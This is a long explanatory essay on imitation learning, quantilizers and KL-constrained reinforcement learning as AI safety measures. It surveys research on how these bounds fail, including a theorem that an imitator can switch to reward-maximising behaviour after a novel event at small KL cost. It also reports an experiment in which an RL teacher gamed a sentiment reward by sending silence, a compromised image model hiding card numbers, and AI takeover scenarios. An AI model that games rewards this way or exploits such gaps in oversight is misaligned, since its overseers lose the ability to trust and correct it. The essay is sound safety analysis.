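When a developer filters each choice separately, the limit on expected harm depends on how the harms combine. Suppose a system makes two unrelated choices, each drawn from the top eighth of what people do. If each choice has its own hidden harm and these harms add up, the expected total is at most eight times the human total. If harm arises only when both choices come from the top eighth, the expected harm is 64 times the human level. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

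Unlike a support bound, a cap on rates can make dangerous delegation rare. A system told only to reach a good enough result might build an unrestricted optimiser to reach it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is bizarre under its base distribution. If one person in a million would respond to the task by launching such an optimiser, a top one per cent filter does so at most once in 10,000 times. A system that merely stays within the support might do it every time, since some human would. The protection weakens as people hand over more of their work to machines, because the cap is k times the human rate.

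### When staying within the support is enough

The support reading is enough in one case, when h is zero, because h/q in Carey's formula is then zero for every q. Since hidden costs are never negative, they can average zero only if every act that people would take has zero hidden cost. The developer can then select as hard as they like, even always taking the highest-scoring human act, without adding any hidden harm.

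The exemption covers only acts in the support. Carey proves that a strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an act that no demonstrator would take. The demonstrations contain no information about how harmful such an act is, so it could do any amount of harm.

Hard limits on human ability are the most promising place to look for hidden harms that humans have exactly zero probability of causing. Suppose a wall can withstand a push from anyone alive. A robot that copies people's pushes, and never pushes harder than some person could, can't knock it down, even if the developer keeps only the strongest pushes. Nobody can type 10,000 share orders in a second, so a trading system that stays within human typing speed can't cause a crash that requires such a burst. In both cases, the probability of a human causing the harm is zero, so it stays zero when multiplied by any k.

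This covers only the harms that human limits rule out. The robot could still push someone off a ledge, and the trader could still defraud a client. Most familiar harms, including theft, fraud, neglect and violence, are things some people do. The support reading allows an imitator to do them at any rate, even if the human rate is one in a trillion.

The limit must also apply to the deployed system as a whole. A wall that no one person could push over may fall when 100 robots push together, even though each push is within the support. A developer relying on a limit of human ability therefore has to account for the number of copies and rule out combinations of actions that no one person could perform.

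### Hidden gains as well as hidden losses

The ceiling rests on the assumption that hidden effects are never good. But people also do good that no score measures, as when a delivery driver notices that an elderly customer has not collected yesterday's parcel. Selection can remove those acts. A human average that includes them can look harmless even when some of the behavior it covers does serious harm.

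Suppose half of all deliveries include unrecorded help worth 10 points and the other half cause unrecorded damage of 10 points. The average hidden effect is zero. If the damaging deliveries are faster and the score measures speed, a filter that keeps the better half leaves a loss of 10 points on every delivery. More generally, if hidden gains can't exceed g per act, Carey's guarantee for the average hidden effect after filtering is

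−h/q − (1 − q) × g/q.

If h is 0, g is 10 and the filter keeps only the top 1 per cent of human acts, the loss can be as large as 990 points per act. This happens if 99 per cent of human acts each do 10 points of hidden good and the 1 per cent that pass the filter each do 990 points of damage.

Carey proves that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some act more often than people do and another less often. Suppose people take each of these acts with probability one in 1,000, and the imitator doubles the first probability and halves the second. Let the first act cause a loss of G and the second a gain of G. People break even on average, but the imitator loses an average of 1.5 × G/1,000 per act. Since G can be arbitrarily large, so can this loss. The imitator satisfies the typicality reading with a tolerance of one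 half to two, so even this stricter reading gives no guarantee here unless it allows no deviation from human probabilities.

Carey also considers tasks where hidden losses have a known maximum but hidden gains do not. The best guarantee then comes from one of two extremes, either always choosing the highest-scoring act or imitating people exactly. If the best act scores 10 and no hidden loss can exceed 3, always choosing that act guarantees at least 7. The setting, perhaps a sealed test environment, limits the damage, so the system doesn't have to resemble people.

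The right assumptions depend on the task. Stacking boxes in an empty warehouse leaves little room for hidden gains, so Taylor's ceiling is a reasonable model. Medical advice and investment decisions can have large hidden effects, good or bad, and almost any act might have them over a long enough period. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

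Carey tested filtering in three games. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because its hidden effect, a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, could never be positive. Filtering did best in the hopping game, which had no guarantee. This is possible because a guarantee limits how bad the worst case can be and doesn't predict the usual result. Carey also notes that the trained systems learned only from samples of human play and copied the filtered play imperfectly, and either problem could break the guarantee.

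### Systems designed to keep rates low

Designers can also build a cap on rates into an imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns while it works and can ask its demonstrator to take over. It keeps models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well each has predicted past choices. It gives each act the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns it. When those models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

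Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator hands in a wallet with probability 0.7 and leaves it with probability 0.3, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator hands it in with probability 0.6, leaves it with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. As long as a correct model is among the leading ones, the imitator never chooses an act on its own more often than the demonstrator would choose it.

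The main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of an event when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. The bound applies to any such event, including one that unfolds over a long history, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones in advance. Requests for help become rarer over time. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's true behaviour matches one of the models the imitator starts with, although these can include all computer programs that run within a certain time.

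Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Some of them want a mix, such as a Michelin star two nights out of three. A client quits once some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who wants a mix may therefore leave because the mix is wrong, even if the agent could have suggested each of the restaurants. A client who always wants a star leaves after the first restaurant without one. The imitator has to recommend each kind of restaurant about as often as the human would to keep a client who wants a mix, but it only has to stay within the support to keep one who always wants a star. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client quit.

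The same kind of bound appears in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which combines several possibly compromised AI models when the developer believes that some are safe but doesn't know which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes its probability under every model. It accepts the output readily if enough models give it similar probabilities, and usually rejects it if only one model is likely to produce it. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

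Suppose two of three models are safe. The compromised model produces a harmful output with probability 0.9, and each safe model produces it with probability one in a million. The algorithm compares the average of the two lowest probabilities with the average of all three, so it accepts the harmful output about once in every 300,000 times it comes up. With R at 100, the overall chance of producing that output is at most one in 10,000, the same ceiling as for a top one per cent filter on human behaviour. The theorem holds for every set of unsafe outputs, even those nobody can describe.

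A majority vote on which outputs are possible would not give this protection, because the harmful output lies within the support of all three models. As with people, the guarantee depends on how safe the reference is. If the supposedly safe models often produce harm, the combination may too. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, so the algorithm would often give no answer.

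### The argument that imitation is probably safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply the idea of a human bound to existential risk. They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans is very unlikely to take total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. They give a short argument for this and rebut six arguments against it.

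The short argument has two premises. The control premise is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. The extinction premise is that very few humans with such control would accept extinction. Taking over and letting everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should imitate well.

The control premise describes the human record, so applying it to an imitator takes a further step. If no human *could* take total control, the act lies outside the support and the support reading is enough. The premise then still holds under any filter on whole trajectories, because selection can't add what no human would do. If taking control is merely very unlikely, the record still limits how likely it can be. Roughly 100 billion people have lived and none has done it, so by the 95 per cent standard the chance per lifetime is below about three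 in 100 billion. Filtering whole lives for the top one per cent could raise that bound to three in a billion, which is still tiny.

But none of those people could run as thousands of copies or think at many times the usual speed, so their record is weak evidence about an imitator that can. Selection at each step weakens the control premise further, because the permitted density ratio grows with every step. Combining demonstrators also weakens it, since the imitator may then have a combination of skills that no single person has. The premise is therefore much more plausible for an imitator made by filtering complete human projects than for one made more capable in the ways developers would actually use.

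The premise that very few people would accept extinction is a claim about rates. "Very few" is more than none, so the support reading allows an imitator that always behaves like one of those few. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would accept extinction. A typical imitator would accept it at the same rate. A filter that kept the top one per cent of demonstrations could raise the rate to as much as one in 100, and a filter that kept only one demonstration in 10,000 could make acceptance certain. The rates would rise this far only if the people who would accept extinction also scored well on whatever the developer measures, which is an empirical question.

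Extinction by this route requires the system to gain control and then accept extinction. If the chance of gaining control is one in a billion and the chance of then accepting extinction is one in 10,000, the chance of both is one in ten trillion. A filter that keeps only the top one per cent of whole trajectories raises this to at most one in 100 billion. If a government or company hands the system control, however, the control premise no longer helps. The safety claim then depends entirely on the extinction premise, and the same filter could raise the chance of accepting extinction to one in 100.

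Cohen and Hutter defend plain imitation, and they describe the training target as "indistinguishability from humans", which is close to typicality. A strongly filtered imitator fails that test, just as a runner who always matches Usain Bolt's record is easy to tell from Bolt. They conclude by contrasting imitators with long-term planning agents trained for maximum competence, and ask regulators to treat the two differently. Filtering an imitator for results makes it more like those agents, so a rule that exempts imitation learners would have to specify how much filtering a developer may apply before the exemption lapses.

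The longer rebuttals also draw on both readings. One opposing argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to the writer Gwern Branwen, is that an imitator might continue a story about a superintelligent AI by carrying out the AI's takeover. They reply that human authors can describe a takeover but can't produce a plan that would work in the real world. This is a claim about what people could do, so filtering whole stories doesn't undermine it. They answer an argument from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about goal-directed reasoning inside an imitator by saying that human goal-directed reasoning is "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality". This reply describes typical people and depends partly on their laziness, which a developer removes by keeping only the most thorough planning.

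Cohen and Hutter come closest to discussing filtering in their response to David Krueger, another AI researcher. As they reconstruct his argument, an imitator may learn to pursue a goal optimally because optimal pursuit is a simpler pattern than human pursuit. They consider a dataset that contains only optimally planned human actions, and object that nobody could build one because humans generally can't recognise which actions are optimally planned. But a filter can rank recordings by profit, speed or tests passed, and keep the best results without anyone judging the plans behind them. They also reply, more convincingly, that no human has ever planned so thoroughly as to take over the world just to be sure of success. No filter on whole human recordings could therefore select such a plan.

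### Is a filter just an optimiser with a short leash?

Other critics accept the ceiling but doubt that it provides much safety. They argue that a filter keeping the top fraction q of outputs is equivalent to a perfect optimiser that may output only log₂(1/q) bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Keeping the top one per cent corresponds to about 6.6 bits. AI safety researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its output, and many found the idea unsatisfactory. If filtering is equivalent to restricting output, it should have the same weaknesses.

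A list of 1,024 strategies drawn at random from the base distribution illustrates the equivalence. An optimiser needs ten bits to name the best one. The list has about a 63 per cent chance of including a strategy from the top 1/1,024 of all strategies. Three more bits make the list eight times as long and raise that chance above 99.9 per cent, so a few extra bits let the optimiser score as well as the filter. Conversely, if strategies are random strings of bits, a plan that takes ten bits to write down turns up about once in 1,024 strings. A slightly stricter filter will find that plan or one that scores at least as well.

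One reply is that the effect of a given number of bits depends on the base distribution. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeed half the time. A filter that keeps the best quarter of their attempts uses two bits, which is only enough to select one human attempt out of four. If the base distribution were random motor commands, nearly every attempt would fail. Getting any coffee would take a far stricter filter and so far more bits, which could be enough to specify plans that no person would follow. The second half of the equivalence assumes something like this random distribution, which is very different from human behaviour.

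The bit count is the density-ratio ceiling on a log scale. An optimiser that picks one of 2ⁿ fresh human samples can make an act at most 2ⁿ times as common as it is among humans, so k = 100 corresponds to about 6.6 bits. The objection therefore restates the guarantee without weakening it. The support reading sets no fixed limit on bits, because it lets the optimiser choose any act within the human support. The bound requires fresh samples for each choice. If the developer reuses a single list and its best-scoring entry is harmful, the optimiser will choose that entry every time.

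The two systems are equivalent in their scores and official outputs, but they may not be equally safe internally. A powerful optimiser restricted to a narrow output channel might search for other ways to affect the outside world, for example by exploiting faults in its memory chips. Ranking human recordings and copying the best ones involves no such search, although a developer would still have to check what the trained imitator had learned.

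The objection is stronger when a system acts many times. Twenty choices of one bit each add up to 20 bits, enough to turn a one-in-a-million harm into a near certainty. Kalai and colleagues find the same limit in their own method. They prove that one response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information, or about 6.7 bits when R is 100, but the leakage can add up over repeated calls. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so eight responses at that rate could leak it.

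## What if the support belongs to the learned model and not to people?

The bounds in the previous section compare a system with the human distribution, but developers have only recordings and a model trained on them to estimate how people would act. When developers filter a language model's outputs, or penalise it for drifting from its starting point, they compare it with that estimate. The support that matters in practice is therefore the model's, which is far larger than the human one.

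### A support that contains everything

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also nonzero. The model's support therefore includes every string, even a forged prescription, a plan for a bank robbery or 500 words of random typing, except where the computer rounds a very small number to zero.

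Training pushes models in this direction. The training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model that can't be certain which tokens people would never write does best by giving all of them a little probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

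model = λ × human distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution.

The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. This idealisation shows how the effect of a little smoothing accumulates over a text. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens come from the smoothing distribution and nobody would ever write them where they appear. The chance that a 500-token text contains none of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

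Developers often deal with this by *truncation*, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero at each step. Hewitt and colleagues interpret truncation as an attempt to recover the human support, which can fail by removing tokens that people would write or by keeping tokens that they wouldn't. One popular rule keeps the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability. When a document begins with "Donald", the language model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so this rule removes every other continuation, including the surnames of other people called Donald. The method that Hewitt and colleagues propose drops a token only if its probability is below a fixed threshold and also low for that particular distribution. If smoothing had exactly the form they assume, and they knew its strength, such a threshold would keep only tokens from the human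 support. No threshold is guaranteed to keep all of them, because people sometimes write extremely rare things.

Truncation works against stray tokens, but it does much less against conduct that no demonstrator would engage in and that takes only ordinary tokens to describe or carry out. There are good reasons for a well-designed learner to assign some probability to such conduct.

### Why an unsure learner allows what people never do

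Suppose an imitator learns from 1,000 recordings of a night nurse answering call bells, and none of the recordings includes a fire. Two models of the nurse behave identically when a call bell rings, but when the fire alarm rings, one evacuates the patients and the other runs for the exit. If the imitator starts by giving these models weights of 99 and 1 per cent, it still has those weights after all 1,000 recordings, because both models fit the recordings equally well.

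A *Bayesian* imitator averages the predictions of its models according to their weights. At the first fire alarm, it therefore has a 1 per cent chance of running for the exit, although the real nurse would never do so. Given the imitator's starting weights and the recordings, 1 per cent is the correct probability.

The gap shrinks in familiar situations but doesn't vanish. If a learner initially assigns equal probability to every rate between 0 and 1, and an act then does not occur in n opportunities, the learner should give it a probability of 1/(n + 2) at the next one. After 1,000 call bells with no patient ignored, the probability that the next patient will be ignored is still about 0.1 per cent.

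Staying within the support therefore no longer rules out harms that people never cause, the one case in which it was enough for safety. The nurse never runs for the exit, but the model does so 1 per cent of the time, and a filter that keeps the top 1 per cent of the model's outputs could make it run every time. The density-ratio ceiling still holds, but it now multiplies the model's rate of harm instead of the nurse's.

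### Two small divergences and an infinite one

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025) examines how this gap affects a standard safeguard. Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to increase some reward while limiting the KL divergence from the original model. The paper sums up this limit as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", where "I" should be a trusted person but is in practice a model of one.

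The argument involves three *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each act in each situation. In the nurse example, they are as follows.

| Policy | Evacuates | Runs for the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted (the nurse) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Base (the Bayesian imitator) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Proposed (the system after reinforcement learning) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The proposed and base policies are identical, so KL(proposed‖base) is zero. KL(trusted‖base) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. But KL(proposed‖trusted) is infinite, because the system sometimes takes an action the nurse never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that this divergence can be infinite however small the other two are.

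Training on the nurse's recordings reduces KL(trusted‖base), which is an average over what the nurse does. This penalises a model heavily for missing something the nurse does, but barely penalises it for adding something the nurse doesn't. A safety claim requires a small divergence in the other direction, KL(proposed‖trusted), which training on recordings does not ensure.

Reinforcement learning can also raise the 1 per cent if running for the exit earns a higher reward. A system that always runs has a divergence from the base policy of ln 100, or about 4.6 *nats*, where each nat corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.7). A developer who allows that much divergence at that moment therefore allows the system to abandon its patients every time.

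### A cheap switch after something new

The paper's main theorem concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised learner that treats every computer program that makes predictions as a possible model of the demonstrator. The learner gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, so it is small for simple things.

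The system has one long lifetime with no restarts, and trusted people choose its first actions. After that it tries to maximise a utility function U, such as total reward, while staying close to a Bayesian imitator of those people. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first fire alarm. Cohen and colleagues prove that when E occurs, for any target value v below the best achievable, some policy exceeds v and has a KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, of less than

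[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] × ln 2 nats.

Here d is a small constant that covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The search needs the product vξ to know when to stop, and v can often be chosen to make that product simple. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that also holds.)

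For every program that models the demonstrator, the proof constructs a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with high utility and follows it. The second program is Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before E can't change their relative weights.

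Every program has such a twin, so when E first occurs, the twins together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's weight. All of them predict that the demonstrator will now pursue high utility. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. The density ratio of the high-utility policy to the imitator is at most 2^Δ, and its natural logarithm is at most Δ × ln 2.

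If Δ is 100 bits, switching to the high-utility policy uses at most 69 nats of the system's allowance. Over a million actions this averages less than 0.0001 nats per action, and the total doesn't increase if the system runs for ten times as long. The system can also imitate faithfully until E happens without using any of this allowance, and save it all for the switch. This works even if the demonstrators "would never, ever behave that way".

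A tight enough limit on the density ratio over the whole lifetime still provides protection. If the twins hold a share of exactly 2^−100, capping that ratio at 100 keeps the chance of following them negligible. The theorem also doesn't show that the high-utility policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue this separately, on the grounds that an advanced system may be able to secure near-maximal reward permanently only by taking control of its reward signal away from people.

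### Why more recordings help so slowly

The number of recordings doesn't appear in the bound. More recordings help only because more events have already happened, so the simplest event that is still new takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in a person's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life.

They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is log₂ log₂ t, where t is the number of steps so far. This function increases by only one bit when t is squared, for example from a billion steps to a billion billion, and the complexity eventually grows even more slowly.

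The proof uses events of the form "step number T arrives". However many steps have passed, some later step has a number with a very short description, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of ten. No real system will reach that step, so the proposition is weaker evidence about a machine with a limited lifetime than its wording suggests. Cohen and colleagues draw a practical parallel with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after developers have collected enormous datasets.

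### A limit that fails even with a perfect copy

*Total variation distance*, an alternative to KL divergence for measuring how far two policies differ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a system maximises its reward within a limit on this distance, the only actions it takes more often than the base policy does are ones that maximise reward.

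This is because moving 1 per cent of the probability counts as the same amount of change wherever it goes. The system gains most by moving it to the highest-scoring action, even if people take that action once in a billion times or never. This argument doesn't depend on errors in the base policy, so it applies even to a perfect imitation. Limiting the KL divergence from a perfect imitation would at least keep the probability of actions people never take at zero.

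### The silent teacher

To test part of the theory, Cohen and colleagues set up written conversations between a teacher and a student. The student's lines came from Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time, and the teacher's came from a system trained by reinforcement learning. A small classifier rated each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

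The untuned Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher. Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for divergence at each token, but the researchers found such a penalty hard to tune. A small penalty no longer restrained the system once it found a good strategy, and a large one kept it from starting to learn. So they built a limit into the system, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three systems with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

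With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with empty messages too, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The system also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies, and so more rewards, into the same number of tokens. With 10 nats, the teacher didn't have enough budget to change the spacing and was only moderately successful at keeping the conversation silent, even though it used nearly the whole budget.

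The researchers then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

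In further training, Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A small divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long conversation looks human, and they recommend that developers track the total divergence.

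The researchers had no human conversations to compare against, so they had to judge whether real teachers would behave this way. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They found it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training. If they are right, the system is further from people than from the model of people. But Mixtral was trained on a huge variety of documents, which may include blank forms and badly copied transcripts. Some of the probability it assigns to silence could accurately reflect those documents rather than uncertainty about teachers.

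The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the high reward did not explain its simplicity, so the researchers did not confirm that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. Mixtral is also not an explicitly Bayesian learner, and Solomonoff induction is not a realistic algorithm. Cohen and colleagues describe both the base model and the training process as too weak to validate the theory directly. They did show that reinforcement learning can find simple, unusual behaviour in an imitator and make it routine with only a small KL divergence.

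### Counting only what every plausible model allows

They propose measuring divergence instead from the *pessimistic* imitator that Cohen and colleagues described earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it, and otherwise asks for help.

A number α between 0 and 1 determines which models count. The imitator ranks its models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. In the nurse example, the model that runs for the exit has a weight of 1 per cent. If α is 0.05, the imitator leaves that model out and evacuates the patients by itself. If α is 0.001, both models count. The lowest probabilities that the two models give to evacuating and to running are then both zero, so the imitator always asks. A smaller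 α makes the imitator safer but more dependent on people.

If w is the starting weight of the true model, the chance that it stays among the leading models forever is at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the pessimistic imitator's probability for an act can't exceed the demonstrator's. A system's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a budget of 10 nats from the imitator guarantees at most 10 nats from the real person. The twins' weight doesn't undermine this guarantee. Adding a twin to the leading models can only lower the imitator's probabilities, because the true model is still among them.

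The imitator's requests for help loosen the guarantee on events, because the combined system's behaviour includes what people do when asked. In the earlier example of two models and a wallet, the imitator leaves the wallet with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.1. Suppose the correct model is the one that leaves it with probability 0.3. A person who is asked then also leaves it with probability 0.3, so the total probability is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, or 1.1 times the human rate. Over 100 such steps, some trajectory could become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as likely as it is for a person. Acts that the demonstrator would never take still have probability zero.

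The theorem that unlikely events stay unlikely accounts for this growth, but its bound is very loose. As an event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks only in proportion to a power of a logarithm. The travel-agent simulation described earlier had 531,441 possible demonstrators and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. With equal starting weights, the true demonstrator would drop out of the leading models with probability at most about five in a billion. But even over a single step, the bound on an event falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than one divided by a number with about 26 quadrillion digits. The theorem shows that such guarantees are possible without restarts, but it doesn't give a usable failure rate.

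The theorem about requests for help is similarly loose. It limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking, which allows infinitely many requests as long as they become rarer. For example, a system that asks with probability 1/√t at step t satisfies this limit and would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. In the travel-agent simulation, the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator asked about 487 times. Practical performance may therefore be much better than the proofs guarantee, although this simulation was tiny and its list of possible demonstrators included the true one.

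Even a perfect version would limit what a system could achieve. In a discussion of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise and reward a cure for malaria without being able to imagine taking the steps that led to it. Another commenter replied that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it too, though normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection and describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

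### The union and the intersection

A Bayesian imitator gives some probability to any act that at least one of its models allows. Its support is therefore the *union* of their supports. The pessimistic imitator acts alone only in ways that every leading model allows, so its support is their *intersection*. If the true model is among the leading ones, then

intersection ⊆ human support ⊆ union,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". When the alarm rings, the union contains both evacuating and running, the human support contains only evacuating, and the intersection is empty. More recordings can close the gap from both sides. Until then, a developer who wants to exclude everything outside the human support has to accept that the intersection also excludes some acts that people would take.

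Cohen and colleagues summarize staying close to a Bayesian imitator as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and staying close to the pessimistic one as "Don't do anything I might never do". They call these the "wouldn't" and "mightn't" principles. The first permits an act unless the imitator can rule it out, and the second forbids an act unless the imitator can rule it in.

The two principles only partly match the support and typicality readings. A KL limit restricts rates, as the typicality reading does, but only on average and relative to a model. The pessimistic imitator satisfies a strict form of the support reading. It also limits how often the system takes each act on its own, which is half of what typicality requires. It sets no minimum rate, so a kind act that the models disagree about may happen only when the imitator asks for help. The readings concern what people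 do, while the "wouldn't" and "mightn't" principles concern what a learner can tell about people from limited evidence.

### Filtering leaves fewer recordings

Filtering the demonstrations before training makes this uncertainty worse. A developer who keeps the best 1 per cent of 10,000 recordings has 100 left. The rule of 1/(n + 2) gives an act that appears in none of the 10,000 a probability of about 0.01 per cent. It gives an act that appears in none of the remaining 100 about 1 per cent, even if nobody in the full set ever did it. The filter can therefore make the model about 100 times as likely to take an act that people never take. It can also make the acts it keeps up to 100 times as common.

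A developer can avoid this loss by training on all the recordings and then selecting among the model's outputs. But this selection can magnify the model's errors, just as it magnifies rare human acts. Training on everything and then again on the best recordings is a compromise, though only experiments can show how much the model retains from the first round.

The pessimistic imitator would respond to a shortage of data by asking for demonstrations more often. Cohen and colleagues point out that when half the models confidently predict one action and half predict another, a single demonstration can nearly double the weight w of the true model. Discarding such a demonstration roughly halves w. Since α must be smaller than w, their bound on the number of requests grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w can make the bound 16 times as large. The discarded recordings may also be the ones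 that show how people handle fires, emergencies and their own mistakes, since such recordings are less likely to score well.

### Attempts to make it practical

No one can run the pessimistic imitator in full, because it would have to weigh every possible program. Restricting it to programs that run within a fixed time makes it computable in principle, but still far too slow to use. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small group of models might stand in for the leading models. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. If all the models share a mistake, their agreement is no evidence that a person would act as they predict.

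Small disagreements between models also add up over long outputs. Suppose we take the lowest probability that any model in a group gives each possible next token, and these add up to 0.99 at every step. A system that asks for help with the remaining 0.01 probability would finish only about 0.7 per cent of 500-token answers without asking. Models with different training can disagree far more than this over wording alone, even when they would all give the same advice.

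*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same set of leading models to block potentially harmful actions. It takes the highest probability of harm that any of these models predicts, rather than the lowest probability of each action, and blocks the action if that probability of harm is too high. The paper tests this in a simulated gambling game with ten possible actions, where a reward above some threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. With a small α, the safeguard blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values it performed much like a simple average over all the models, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

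The game had at most 1,024 possible models, so the researchers could check them all. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the Bayesian average is difficult for larger problems, and that finding the leading models is much harder.

Consensus sampling, the method from Kalai and colleagues described in the previous section, is similar to the pessimistic imitator but more practical, since it needs only a handful of models. It compares whole outputs instead of single tokens, and it abstains where the pessimistic imitator would ask for help. In a test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts, and its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent to zero as the researchers allowed it more tries. But with only 30 attempts, the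 true failure rate could be as high as 12 per cent, and the other two sources were the same model, so they agreed far more than separately trained models would.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines language models in several ways, one of which is another version of the minimum. It takes the lowest probability that any model gives to a whole string, then rescales these values to add up to 1. Of all combinations, this one has the smallest worst-case density ratio relative to the models. But rescaling leaves no probability for asking a person. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.01, rescaling multiplies each by 100, so the combination can produce a string up to 100 times as often as a person would, even if one of the models is a perfect copy of that person. The intersection of the models' supports also excludes nothing, because every language model gives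 every string some probability.

The simpler problem of estimating the Bayesian average also remains unsolved at scale. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) analyses the safety of an AI designed to make predictions without goals of its own. Its open directions include approximating the Bayesian posterior (the weights a learner should give its models after seeing the data) efficiently and with well-calibrated uncertainty.

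## What happens when systems are kept within support but not near usual behaviour?

Machine learning researchers have tested this in two areas, mainly to improve performance rather than safety. One is offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed log of someone else's behaviour. The other is training language models on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Learning from a fixed log

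In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying things out. In offline reinforcement learning, it never acts during training and learns only from a log of situations, actions and rewards. The log is produced by a *behaviour policy*, which may be a person, a group of people or another program. The goal is to do better than the behaviour policy, so imitating it isn't enough.

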